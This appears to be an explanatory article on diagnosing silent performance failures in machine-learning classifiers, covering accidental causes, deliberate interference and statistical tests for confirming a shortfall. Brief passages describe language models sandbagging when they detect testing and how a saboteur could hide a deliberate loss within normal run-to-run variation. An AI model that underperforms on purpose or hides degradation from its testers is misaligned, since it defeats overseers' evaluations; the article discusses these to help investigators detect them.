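# Silent failure in machine-learning classifiers: how to tell a broken model from a deliberately degraded one

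## What a silent failure is and what can cause one

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. It might mark emails as spam or not spam, separate chest scans that show a tumour from those that don't, or name the object in a photograph. A machine-learning classifier learns its sorting rule from examples instead of having it written by hand. Developers gather examples with the right answers attached, called labels, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the labels.

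Developers usually split the labelled examples into three parts. The training procedure fits the weights to the training set. Developers use the validation set to choose, for example, how long to train and which version to keep. They use the test set, or held-out test, only to measure the finished classifier.

Accuracy is the share of examples that the classifier gets right. Loss is the quantity that training minimizes, and for most classifiers it is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. With two categories, a correct answer has a loss of 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.67 at p = 0.51. Both count equally toward accuracy, so the loss can get worse while the accuracy stays the same.

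A silent failure occurs when a classifier runs and returns predictions without any error, but performs worse than it should. A loud failure is a crash, a hang or an error message. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides more general terms for engineers of dependable systems. It calls the cause a fault, the wrong service that reaches the user a failure, and a failure that comes without a warning "unsignaled". It uses "silent failure" only for a system that delivers nothing at all, which is nearly the opposite of the meaning here. A fault can lie dormant for years until an input or unrelated change activates it.

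### Why a learning system keeps running

A conventional program often stops when something goes wrong. If a function that requires a number receives text, the program halts and the developer gets a line number. This happens because the code specifies what input the function accepts. A training procedure requires little more than arrays of numbers in matching shapes. Wrong labels have the same shape as right ones, so they don't cause an error.

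In his 2019 essay *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes a bug that can cause a silent failure. Developers often enlarge a set of training images by mirroring some of them left to right. If the label depends on direction, as with an arrow that points left or right, the developer has to change the label too, and Karpathy imagines one who forgets. The classifier can still be fairly accurate, because the network can learn to recognise mirrored images, from backwards lettering for instance, and reverse its answer for them. It does worse on images without such a cue. A plain arrow on a white background appears in training under both labels, and if the two directions are equally common and the code mirrors half of all images, the network can do no better than guess. Karpathy writes that most of the time a misconfigured network "will train but silently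 work a bit worse". He recommends running a series of small checks on the training code and predicting the result of each one beforehand.

The libraries that a developer's code relies on can also fail silently. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks*, reviewed 1,168 closed bug reports for Keras, a programming interface to Google's TensorFlow library, and found 77 reproducible silent bugs. Nearly 30% involved wrong calculations, and 13% occurred when a user saved and reloaded a model. In one save-and-reload case, a toy classifier scored 100% after training, but when the user saved it and immediately reloaded it, it scored 50% on the same four examples with no warning.

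Tambon and colleagues attribute that drop to altered weights, but the output they print does not quite fit this explanation. The loss stayed at zero after the reload, and a classifier that mislabels half of its examples cannot have a loss of zero on them. A fault in the accuracy calculation would better explain both numbers, and would mean that the classifier itself was working.

Automatic testing catches few of these bugs because a testing tool needs a rule, called an oracle, for deciding that a result is wrong. A tool can detect a crash without knowing the right output, but for most silent bugs somebody has to work out that output first, case by case. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, used a language model to derive such rules from old bug reports and found 31 previously unknown silent bugs in the PyTorch library. Of these,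 74% had gone undetected for more than three years, and 96% would have escaped a common automatic check that runs the same operation on a CPU and a GPU and compares the results.

### Causes that nobody intended

Bugs in code are an obvious cause, and they can be far from the code that a developer has just written. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one in its Claude models, which are language models that choose each next word from a list of probabilities, much as a classifier chooses a category. A fast approximate routine for finding the most probable words sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. A workaround from December 2024 hid the bug until August 2025, when engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the problem that made it necessary. The bug's behaviour also changed depending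 on whether debugging tools were switched on.

A bad configuration can do as much harm as a bug, even when all the code is correct. In the same weeks, Anthropic's systems sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones, and users got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but a routine change in load balancing raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Training settings can also cause failures. Karpathy warns about copying a schedule for the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) from another project. A schedule that suits one dataset may shrink the rate almost to zero too early on another, so the classifier stops improving before it performs well.

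Data can also have faults, such as wrong labels, missing values, duplicates, or too few examples of a category. According to an introductory chapter on machine-learning pipelines published by O'Reilly, most failures of a training pipeline, such as bugs, misconfiguration and broken hardware, also occur in ordinary data processing. Learning systems differ in that the distribution of their data can also make them fail silently.

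Defective hardware is a less familiar cause. In silent data corruption, a faulty chip computes wrong results without signalling an error. Facebook began investigating the problem in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports hundreds of affected processors in the company's data centres. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) describes how a flipped bit can affect training. The flip alters a weight or an intermediate value, training continues from the corrupted state, and small disturbances can add up over a long run. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), such corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected GPU interruptions while Meta trained Llama 3. That figure counts only corruption that interrupted training, so it leaves out any that went undetected.

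Finally, a classifier may become less accurate because its inputs have changed since training, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or spammers change their wording. No component is defective, and accuracy on the old test set stays the same, so you can detect the decline only by testing the classifier on recent labelled examples.

### Causes that somebody intended

Interference is a deliberate act, by a person or a model, that makes a classifier perform worse. Insiders have the most ways to interfere, because someone who can edit the code, settings or stored weights can deliberately reproduce almost any accidental fault. In 2024, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accused an intern of interfering with its training runs.

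An outsider can tamper with a classifier through its training data. Many developers collect examples from the web or buy labels from contractors, and whoever supplies this data can corrupt it to change what the model learns. This attack, called poisoning, requires no access to the developer's machines.

The owner may also limit the product, often for defensible reasons. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated monitors that check requests to its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex for signs of suspicious cyber activity and route high-risk traffic to a less cyber-capable model. Although OpenAI disclosed this, a customer who had not read about it and whose harmless request triggered a monitor might see only an unexplained drop in quality.

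The model itself can also cause a silent failure by sandbagging, which means showing less ability in a test than it has. This concern applies mainly to large language models, which people now use as classifiers by asking them to label text, and which may detect from a prompt's wording that they are being tested. It is hardly worth considering for an ordinary image classifier of the older kind.

### One symptom, two explanations

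Most honest faults have a deliberate counterpart that looks the same from outside.

| What the investigator finds | If nobody meant it | If somebody meant it |
|---|---|---|
| Many labels in one category are wrong | An annotator misunderstood the instructions | Someone flipped the labels |
| The stored weights differ from those that training produced | A defective chip corrupted them | Someone altered them |
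| A setting has a harmful value | Someone made a typing mistake or kept an old default | Someone chose the value to spoil the result |
| The model scores badly on a test | The model is weak | The model is holding back |

Experiments can identify the faults in the first column, such as wrong labels or a bad setting, and can prove that a fault did the damage by correcting it and checking that accuracy recovers. They generally can't show which of the other two columns applies, because a learning rate of 0.1 in place of 0.01 has the same effect on training whoever typed it and for whatever reason. Judging intent requires other evidence, above all provenance (the record of where code, data and weights came from and who changed them when), but also what people wrote to each other and whether anyone tried to hide the change. The last row is a partial exception. If an experiment draws out the missing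 ability, that rules out plain weakness, but it doesn't prove the ability was deliberately hidden, since a poorly designed test can also conceal ability.

A deliberate choice can cause a fault even if nobody meant harm. Avizienis and colleagues call a fault malicious only if the person who introduced it aimed to cause harm. They divide non-malicious faults into mistakes, which people don't realise they are making, and bad decisions, which people make on purpose, often to save money or gain speed, without seeing that the result is a fault. They also allow for incompetence, and when the consequences are grave they would leave it to a board of inquiry or a court to judge whether someone was incompetent.

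An episode from the spring of 2026 shows how far experiments get. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had become worse, and Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reported speculation that the company was trying to save money. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

- On March 4 the company lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to cut long waits. Its own tests had shown slightly lower quality at that setting.
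- On March 26 it shipped a change that was supposed to clear old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour. A bug made the software clear it again on every later turn.
- On April 16 it added an instruction to keep answers short. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm, but a broader set later revealed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

The caching bug was a mistake in Avizienis and colleagues' sense, and the other two changes were decisions. Anthropic also stated that it never intentionally degrades its models. In the change of March 4, the company chose the setting, accepted a small loss and announced the change inside the product, but the loss was not its aim. Whether this change contradicts Anthropic's statement depends on the meaning of "intentionally", and further testing of the software would not settle it. The technical account did not settle the matter for every user,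 and Fortune (2026) quoted one who accused the company of having "pretended nothing was wrong".

### The order of the investigation

Someone should copy the code, settings, data, weights and logs before anyone repairs anything, because a repair can overwrite the evidence of who changed what.

1. Confirm that the shortfall is real and larger than chance would produce.
2. Run held-out tests that expose where the classifier fails, including tests on slices (defined subsets of the inputs, such as one hospital or one type of camera).
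3. Check the training and prediction code, with its settings.
4. Compare the system with a reference implementation, a trusted version whose outputs or accuracy are known.
5. Swap components one at a time between the suspect system and a good one, and see which swap removes the shortfall.
6. Inspect the data, the hardware and the stored weights.
7. Where sandbagging is a serious possibility, test for ability that the model does not show.
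8. Weigh the evidence of intent.

An outsider who can only query the model must work from its outputs, without access to its code, data or hardware.

Quick checks for common causes come early because that order saves time on average. Suppose check A takes c_A hours and finds the fault with probability p_A, and check B takes c_B hours and finds it with probability p_B. Running A first takes c_A + (1 − p_A)·c_B hours on average, since B is necessary only if A finds nothing. This is less than the average for the reverse order whenever p_A/c_A is greater than p_B/c_B, so A should go first in that case. If reviewing recent changes to the settings takes one hour and has a 30% chance of finding the fault, while retraining on other machines takes 40 hours and has a 2% chance, then starting with the settings takes 29 hours on average and starting with the machines takes about 41.

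Those probabilities are invented, but there is some evidence about which causes are common. *How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examined outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines and found that most had nothing specifically to do with machine learning. According to *Demystifying ML in Production* (McGlohon, 2021), 30% of the causes in that study were inherent to machine learning and 40% to distributed systems, in which many computers work together. Typical causes were badly validated software releases and overloaded servers. The study covers only outages that people at one company noticed and wrote up, so it probably undercounts silent failures. It also did not sort causes by intent, so it gives no rate for deliberate interference.

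Investigators leave intent until last partly because it takes more effort to establish, and partly because they have no particular act to ask anyone about until they know which component failed and when it changed. A wrong accusation also does more harm than an afternoon wasted on code review.

The arithmetic above assumes a single fault, so the search can stop once that fault is found. Each of Anthropic's two incidents had three causes, which overlapped or followed closely on one another. The investigator therefore measures again after each repair and resumes the search if part of the shortfall remains.

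## Is the shortfall real? Separating it from chance

A shortfall is the gap between the accuracy a classifier achieves and the accuracy it should achieve. Chance affects both figures. A test set is a sample of the inputs the classifier will receive, and another sample would give a slightly different accuracy. Training also involves random choices, so repeating it produces a slightly different classifier. These two effects alone can lower accuracy by one or two points, and an investigator who ignores them may spend weeks looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

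### Where the expected accuracy comes from

An earlier version of the same classifier is usually the best baseline, provided that the investigator reruns it instead of copying its score from a report. The test set or scoring code may have changed since then.

Even a correctly measured old score can be too high to expect again. Suppose a developer trained ten versions and kept the one with the best test score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. (The standard deviation measures spread, and about two-thirds of values in a bell curve lie within one standard deviation of the mean.) With a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a model retrained in the same way would score 0.9 points lower on average than the old one, even if nothing was wrong. Leakage, in which information from the test examples reaches the model during training,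 also inflates the old score, so a developer who repairs a leak should expect measured accuracy to fall.

A published result deserves less trust, because it depends on someone else's code, data and settings. Stanford DAWN's *Deep Learning Pitfalls Encountered while Developing DAWNBench* (2018) describes two attempts to match published accuracies for ResNet, a widely used family of image classifiers. In the first, a bug in a popular framework's fast example program left the final model 5% below the original ResNet. The published figure was a sound target in that case, and the shortfall came from a real fault. In the second, the team used another framework's sample program and never reached the published accuracy, even after consulting the developers. It is unclear from the team's account whether the program or the figure was wrong.

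A difference in set-up can matter far more than a bug. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, trained one type of image classifier to recognise 102 kinds of flower. It averaged 63.7% when training started from random weights and 99.6% when it started from weights already trained on other images. Someone who took the higher figure as a target but started from random weights would fall about 36 points short without any bug. They also swapped the dataset's usual training and test sets to get more training images, so neither figure is comparable with a result on the standard split.

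Published figures also tend to come from a single training run. For *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020) sampled papers from leading conferences and found 225 that involved training and evaluating deep-learning systems. Only about 19.5% of these used repeated identical training runs to measure how much the results varied.

For a new task, developers may have no benchmark except human agreement, the share of examples to which two people independently give the same label. It shows roughly how hard the task is, but a classifier can score higher. Suppose there are two categories and each person mislabels a random 5% of examples. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples. A perfect classifier, marked against one person's labels, would score 95%. Agreement can also be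 misleadingly high if both people misread the instructions in the same way. It also doesn't show how much a particular program can learn from a particular dataset, so a classifier that scores below it may have nothing wrong with it.

### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose an old model gets 1,880 of 2,000 test examples right (94.0%), and its replacement gets 1,850 of the same examples right (92.5%).

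The standard error of an accuracy is the standard deviation it would show across many test sets of the same size. If p is the accuracy and n the number of examples, it equals

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06/2,000), or 0.53 percentage points, for the old model and 0.59 points for the new one. About 95% of the time, a measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true one, so the old model's true accuracy is probably between 93.0% and 95.0%, and the new model's between 91.3% and 93.7%.

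The formula assumes that each example is drawn independently. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) compared the formula's predictions with the spread they observed when resampling the data of three classification tasks, and the predictions fitted reasonably well. They warn that the true spread is wider when errors are correlated. If the 2,000 examples are ten scans from each of 200 patients, a model that misreads one scan of a patient will probably misread the others too, so the test set contains less information than 2,000 independent examples would.

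For two independent samples, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which here is 0.79 points. Dividing the 1.5-point fall by 0.79 gives z ≈ 1.9. The probability of a difference at least this large between two equally accurate models (the p-value) is about 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A p-value of 0.06 is weak evidence of a fall, though some developers would wrongly take it to mean that nothing has changed. If the true fall were exactly 1.5 points, this test would give a p-value below the threshold slightly less than half the time.

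### Comparing the two models example by example

The calculation above treats the two accuracies as if they came from different test sets. In fact both models answered the same 2,000 questions, and an investigator who has kept the individual answers can count how they changed:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 1,830 | 50 |
| Old model wrong | 20 | 100 |

McNemar's test, a paired test named after the psychologist Quinn McNemar, uses only the 70 examples on which exactly one model is right. If the models were equally accurate, each of these would be as likely to favour one as the other, like 70 tosses of a fair coin. With b examples newly wrong and c newly right, the statistic is

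(b − c)²/(b + c) = (50 − 20)²/(50 + 20) = 900/70 ≈ 12.9.

The p-value is about 0.0003. The same two accuracies that gave doubtful evidence now give strong evidence.

Pairing helps so much because the two models make many of the same errors. If their errors were independent, they would share only about 9 of them (0.06 × 0.075 × 2,000), and exactly one model would be right on about 252 examples. A net loss of 30 among those 252 would give z = 30/√252 ≈ 1.9, the same as before. The models actually share 100 errors. Those examples add noise to the unpaired comparison, because a test set with more of them would lower both accuracies, but they cancel when the investigator compares the two models example by example. The standard error of the difference drops from 0.79 points to 0.42, which puts the true fall between about 0.7 and 2.3 points.

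When few answers have changed, McNemar's formula gives p-values that are too small, and an exact coin-toss calculation is safer. With 8 examples newly wrong and 2 newly right, the formula gives p ≈ 0.06 and the exact calculation gives 0.11.

A paired test also requires the old model's prediction for every example, so a team that records only the overall accuracy has to find the old weights and run them again. Saving predictions with every release avoids this.

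How the shortfall was noticed also matters. A team that tests its classifier on fresh examples every week, with a significance threshold of 0.05, will on average get more than one false alarm a year about a fall in accuracy, even if nothing is wrong with the classifier. An investigator who then analyses only the week that raised the alarm is using a result that was selected because it was low. Repeating the comparison on new examples avoids this problem.

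### How many test examples are enough

Before collecting those examples, the investigator can work out how many the comparison needs. For two independent samples, the number in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 to a power of 80%, which means the test detects a real fall of the chosen size four times out of five. For a fall from 95% to 94%, the bracket equals 0.0475 + 0.0564 = 0.1039, and the formula gives about 8,150 examples for each model. Smaller falls require many more examples, with a fall from 95% to 94.5% requiring about 31,000 for each model.

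Pairing replaces the bracketed term with the share of examples on which exactly one model is right. If that share is 3.5%, as in the worked example, about 2,750 examples are enough to detect a one-point fall. The share is lowest when the two models are closely related, such as one set of weights before and after a small adjustment. Separately trained networks disagree more often. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained many copies of a small ResNet with the same procedure on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories. Any two copies gave different answers on about 10.7% of the test images, though in some of those cases both were wrong.

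### Why one retraining proves little

McNemar's test compares two specific trained models. If an engineer has moved the same weights to a new server, the test is all the investigator needs, because no training has taken place. If the new model comes from a new training run, the test can show that it is worse than the old one, but not that anything went wrong in training.

Two honest training runs can produce models with significantly different accuracy. Coakley and Gundersen trained ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 a hundred times. Accuracy averaged 92.05% with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so the gap between two random runs has a standard deviation of 0.61 × √2 = 0.86 points. Each model makes about 800 errors on the 10,000 test images, so there are at most 1,600 images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. The standard error of a paired comparison is therefore at most √1,600/10,000,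 or 0.40 points. If the gaps follow a bell curve, at least a third of such pairs would differ significantly under McNemar's test, although the code, data and settings were identical. Those differences are real, in that the worse model would also do worse on new photographs, but no fault caused them.

Pham and colleagues divide the sources of this variation into two groups. The first is the training method, which randomizes the starting weights, the order of the examples, the changes made to the images, and which parts of the network are switched off during training (called dropout). These all come from a random-number generator, so a developer can repeat them by fixing the generator's starting value, called the seed. The second is the software and hardware. Parallel processes may deliver data in a different order each time, and a library may time several routines and choose the fastest. A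 graphics processor also adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and because computers round after each step, (A + B) + C can differ slightly from A + (B + C).

Fixing the seed does not remove this second kind of randomness. Pham and colleagues trained a large image classifier 16 times with every seed fixed, and its accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. Of the 901 researchers and practitioners who answered their survey, 83.8% did not know or were unsure whether such variation existed. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) compared 50 training runs of a ResNet that all used one seed with 50 that used different seeds. The standard deviation of accuracy with a single seed was 74% of the standard deviation with different ones. The paper concludes that processor randomness dominates, which is a little strong, because the variance (the square of the standard deviation)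 with a single seed was 55% of the variance with different ones.

Trying to divide the variation between sources may be a mistake. Summers and Dinneen varied one source at a time, with 100 trainings for each, and every source or combination gave nearly the same standard deviation, between 0.21 and 0.26 points. They then changed a single starting weight by one bit, the smallest amount the computer could represent. After three passes through the training data, the altered model was at 41% accuracy and the original at 31%. Both ended near 90%, but across 100 repeats of the experiment, the standard deviation of final accuracy was 0.21 points. Training amplifies any difference, however small, until it has about the same effect as a new seed. The exception was linear models, which have no hidden layers. The one-bit change altered none of their test predictions.

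An investigator can't rule out chance by retraining with the old seed. Almost any edit to a neural network's training code changes the rounding somewhere, so the next run is in effect a new random draw. If accuracy drops after the edit, the cause may be the edit or chance.

Chance alone can produce a large shortfall. In one set of 16 identical training runs by Pham and colleagues, a small network for reading handwritten digits reached 99.0% accuracy at best, but four runs ended below 20%. Chance can also reverse a comparison between single runs. In the same researchers' tests with fixed seeds, ResNet56 averaged 91.2% and the smaller ResNet38 90.3%, but the worst ResNet56 run scored 90.4% and the best ResNet38 run 91.4%. In simulations by Bouthillier and colleagues, based on the variation they measured in five tasks, comparing one run of each method falsely indicated an improvement about 10%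 of the time and missed a meaningful improvement about 75% of the time.

### How many retrainings to run

The number of retrainings needed depends mainly on how much the particular classifier varies. Coakley and Gundersen provide the largest set of measurements of this variation. They ran 186 experiments, 28 on image classification and the rest on forecasting, with 100 seeds each. They made the software deterministic so that only the seed varied. Standard deviations for the image classifiers ranged from 0.17 to 1.78 points.

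If σ is the standard deviation of accuracy between runs and δ is the fall to detect, the number of trainings needed on each side is roughly

k = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 15.7 × σ²/δ².

The table shows this formula's results for some of their measurements. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories, Oxford Flowers is the flower dataset, and the number in each classifier's name is how many layers it has.

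| Classifier and dataset | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) | Trainings per side to detect a 1-point fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110, CIFAR-10 | 93.56% | 0.17 | 1.03 | fewer than 3 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 91.19% | 0.22 | 1.18 | fewer than 3 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 92.05% | 0.61 | 3.19 | 6 |
| ResNet56, CIFAR-100 | 67.94% | 1.41 | 6.58 | 32 |
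| ResNet101, Oxford Flowers | 81.00% | 1.78 | 9.02 | 50 |

The formula treats σ as known. Anyone estimating σ from the same few runs should add one or two more runs and use at least three or four in total.

Across the image classifiers, neither size nor average accuracy reliably predicted the spread. On CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet56 varies about three times as much as either its smaller or its larger relative. Five of the 100 ResNet56 runs were also unusually bad by a standard rule for outliers, so three or four retrainings could easily miss the low end of the range. A team should therefore measure the spread of its own classifier while it still works, because it can't establish the normal range after something has broken.

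Shortening training runs to save compute is counterproductive, because results vary more by chance early in training. Coakley and Gundersen's ResNet20 runs differed by up to 11 points after 10 passes through the data, but by only 1.2 after the full 200.

In the worked example, the conclusion depends heavily on σ. If the new model came from a retraining, and the scores of earlier retrainings on the same 2,000 examples had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, two runs of a healthy pipeline would differ by 1.5 points or more about 8% of the time. The investigator could then conclude that the new model is worse, but not that the pipeline is. With a standard deviation of 0.2 points, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than one in a million pairs of runs.

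*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a protocol for developers who can do only a few training runs. For each seed, the developer trains both versions of the model and records the difference in accuracy. A bootstrap then repeatedly resamples these differences to find a plausible range for their average. A sign-flip test repeatedly reverses the signs of the differences at random, and its p-value is the fraction of repetitions in which the average is at least as far from zero as the real one. The developer claims a change only if the whole range lies above zero and the p-value is below 0.05.

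Du tried this with three seeds on two image datasets and one of news headlines, using small training changes meant to raise accuracy by up to two points. On the headlines, one change raised accuracy by an average of 1.03 points (range 0.76 to 1.20). An unpaired t-test gave p = 0.003, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.24. No gain was significant under the protocol, and Du presents this caution as a strength.

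With three seeds, however, the test could not have found a significant difference. Three differences have only 2³ = 8 patterns of signs, and the two in which all signs agree always give an average at least as extreme as the observed one. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/8 = 0.25, even for a gain of 50 points. With five seeds the minimum is 0.0625, which is still above the usual 0.05 threshold, and with six it is 0.031. Du's check for false alarms is also weak because it compared identical versions under identical seeds, so every difference was exactly zero. Training the two copies with different seeds would have tested whether chance variation causes false alarms.

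It is also doubtful that sharing a seed helps much. Du argues that the two versions will tend to do well or badly together, which reduces the variance of their difference:

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y).

X and Y are the two accuracies, and their covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when they tend to rise and fall together. A positive covariance is plausible if each seed also selects a different split of the data, because both versions then use the same easy or hard split. With a fixed split, Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests that any change to the training will remove most of the correlation between the two accuracies.

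Training four models with the old pipeline and four with the new one, all with different seeds, takes eight runs instead of the twelve that six pairs require. There are 70 ways to divide eight results into two groups of four, so if all four old models beat all four new ones, the two-sided p-value is 2/70, or 0.029. This only works when the fall is large compared with the spread, but the table shows that a fall of a point or two is large enough for many classifiers.

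With enough retrainings, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore also ask whether the better method wins often enough to matter, and suggest a threshold of 75% of paired runs. If both sets of results follow bell curves of equal width, that threshold corresponds to a difference of about one standard deviation. They found that the choice of training and test examples caused the most variation, while the starting weights generally caused less than half as much variance. An investigator who varies only the seed can establish that one pipeline does worse on this split of the data, but the result might differ on another split.

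### Deliberate losses within normal variation

Confirming a shortfall does not reveal its cause, however small the p-value. Deliberate interference can also go unconfirmed if the loss is small enough to sit inside normal variation. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.6 points between runs, then by the formula above, detecting a loss of 0.3 points takes 63 trainings on each side, and few teams could run that many. Someone who knows the spread can choose a loss too small for the team's tests to detect.

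Somebody could even interfere without introducing any fault, by training a classifier with 20 seeds and delivering the worst result. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.6 points, that result would on average be 1.1 points below the mean. The code, data and settings would all pass inspection. An investigator could retrain with 19 new seeds and see where the delivered model ranks. An honestly chosen seed would come last of the 20 only 5% of the time, but that is often enough to happen to an innocent developer.

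## Designing held-out tests that expose the fault

After confirming a shortfall, the investigator needs to find which inputs it affects. The developers' test set may be little help. If it shares patients with the training set, has wrong labels or includes too few of the inputs the classifier gets wrong, the classifier can score well on it and still do badly in use.

### Splitting by person, site or date

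Developers usually split their examples into training and test sets at random. That works when the examples are independent, but many datasets contain groups of related examples. A brain scan, for instance, is a stack of cross-sections, and a random split puts some of each patient's cross-sections in the training set and others in the test set. The network can then learn to recognise the patient, perhaps from the scanner's noise or the position of the head, and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training.

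*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer’s Disease Diagnosis*, a review of 44 studies, describes a team that got 94% accuracy when it split a dataset by cross-section and 66% when it split the same dataset by person. *Information leakage and performance overestimation in EEG-based schizophrenia detection* covers 95 papers on diagnosing schizophrenia from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% for methods with leakage and 86% for methods without it. The two medians come from different papers with different data, so leakage may not account for the whole gap.

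The right way to split examples into training and test sets depends on what will be new to the classifier in use. If it will see new patients, all of a patient's examples should be in the same set. If it will be used at other hospitals, the test examples should come from hospitals that contributed nothing to training. If it will be used next year, the test examples should be later than the last training example. A simple way to split by patient is to pass each patient number through a hash function, which turns it into a fixed but random-looking number. Patients whose result ends in 00 to 19 go in the test set. A patient who returns for another scan a year later is then assigned to the same set as before.

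Splitting by date makes a difference only if the data change over time. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured the effects of many such choices on 2,047 tabular datasets. It used AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, ignoring time inflated AUC by 0.023 on average. The effect was close to zero on datasets without real change over time.

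Stricter splits leave fewer independent groups to test on. If two of ten hospitals are held out, the result depends heavily on which two. Holding out each hospital in turn takes ten training runs but gives a result for every site.

### Removing near-duplicates

A split by person requires names or numbers, which images from the web often lack. ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, has long been the standard test for image classifiers. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites a study that found duplicate images in ImageNet's training and validation sets.

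Comparing file hashes finds exact copies but misses cropped or resized ones, because any change to the file changes the hash. To find those, the investigator can run every image through an existing network, compare the lists of numbers it computes, and look at the closest pairs.

If the classifier is already trained, the quickest fix is to remove the copies from the test set and score the classifier again. Suppose 20% of the test examples are copies, and the classifier gets all of them right but only 90% of the others. Its measured accuracy is 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 90% = 92%, which is two points too high.

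In another single-author preprint, *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) copied 20% of the test rows into the training data of eight small datasets. AUC rose by 0.0152 on average. It rose by 0.0255 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and can memorise individual rows, but by only 0.0065 for logistic regression, which can't easily do so. Duplicates can therefore hide a silent failure when a new classifier memorises more than the old one, because its larger gain from the copies can cancel out a real loss on new inputs.

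### Checking for leakage

Test information can also reach a model without copying. The table gives the average inflation, in AUC points, that Sharma and Roth measured for several common mistakes.

| Mistake | Inflation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the inputs with averages from all the data | −0.01 | Sharma |
| Filling in missing values with medians from all the data | −0.11 | Sharma |
| Copying 20% of the test rows into training | 1.52 | Sharma |
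| Using the test labels when choosing input variables | 1.93 | Sharma |
| Replacing a category with its average label across all the data | 2.42 | Sharma |
| Choosing a model configuration by its test score | 4.0 | Roth |
| Reporting the best of ten random seeds | 4.5 | Roth |

The two preprints used different datasets, so small differences between their rows mean little. Both found that rescaling on all the data, a textbook example of leakage, has almost no effect, and that mistakes involving the test labels or scores have a much larger one. Neither tested image or text classifiers.

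A developer who replaces a category with its average label can easily leak test labels by computing the averages on all the data. For example, each postcode might be replaced with the share of customers there who defaulted on a loan. If a postcode has two customers and one is in the test set, that customer's own label is half of the average. Sharma showed this with a column of random categories unrelated to the labels. Computing the averages on all the data raised AUC by 5.87 points when each category had about two rows, and by 0.61 points when each had fifty.

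An investigator can use the same trick as a check by adding a random column to a copy of the data and running the whole pipeline. The score should not improve. The investigator can also shuffle all the labels before the pipeline starts. With two equally common categories, accuracy should then be about 50%, and a score reliably above that means test labels are reaching the model. But shuffling also breaks the link between a patient and a diagnosis, so this check will miss a bad split.

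Leakage is common in published research. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022). The running list that Princeton hosts under the same title had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Among the reviews on the list, the share of affected papers ranges from 18 of 122 in one on neuroimaging to all 17 in one on satellite imaging. In *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, the list's compilers write that they suspect the total is a vast underestimate.

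A more recent review, *Are AI Neuroimaging Models Ready for Clinical Use?*, was much more favourable, rating 93.4% of 91 studies as having a low risk of leakage. But the reviewers relied on each study's description of its own methods, which may not reveal leakage. When Kapoor and Narayanan reran four well-known studies that predicted civil wars, they found leakage in every one, and none of the errors was visible from reading the papers.

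### The Epic sepsis model

Some leaks come from an input that arrives too late to be useful. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that repeatedly scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

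*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found an AUC of 0.63 for the model over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model gave alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%).

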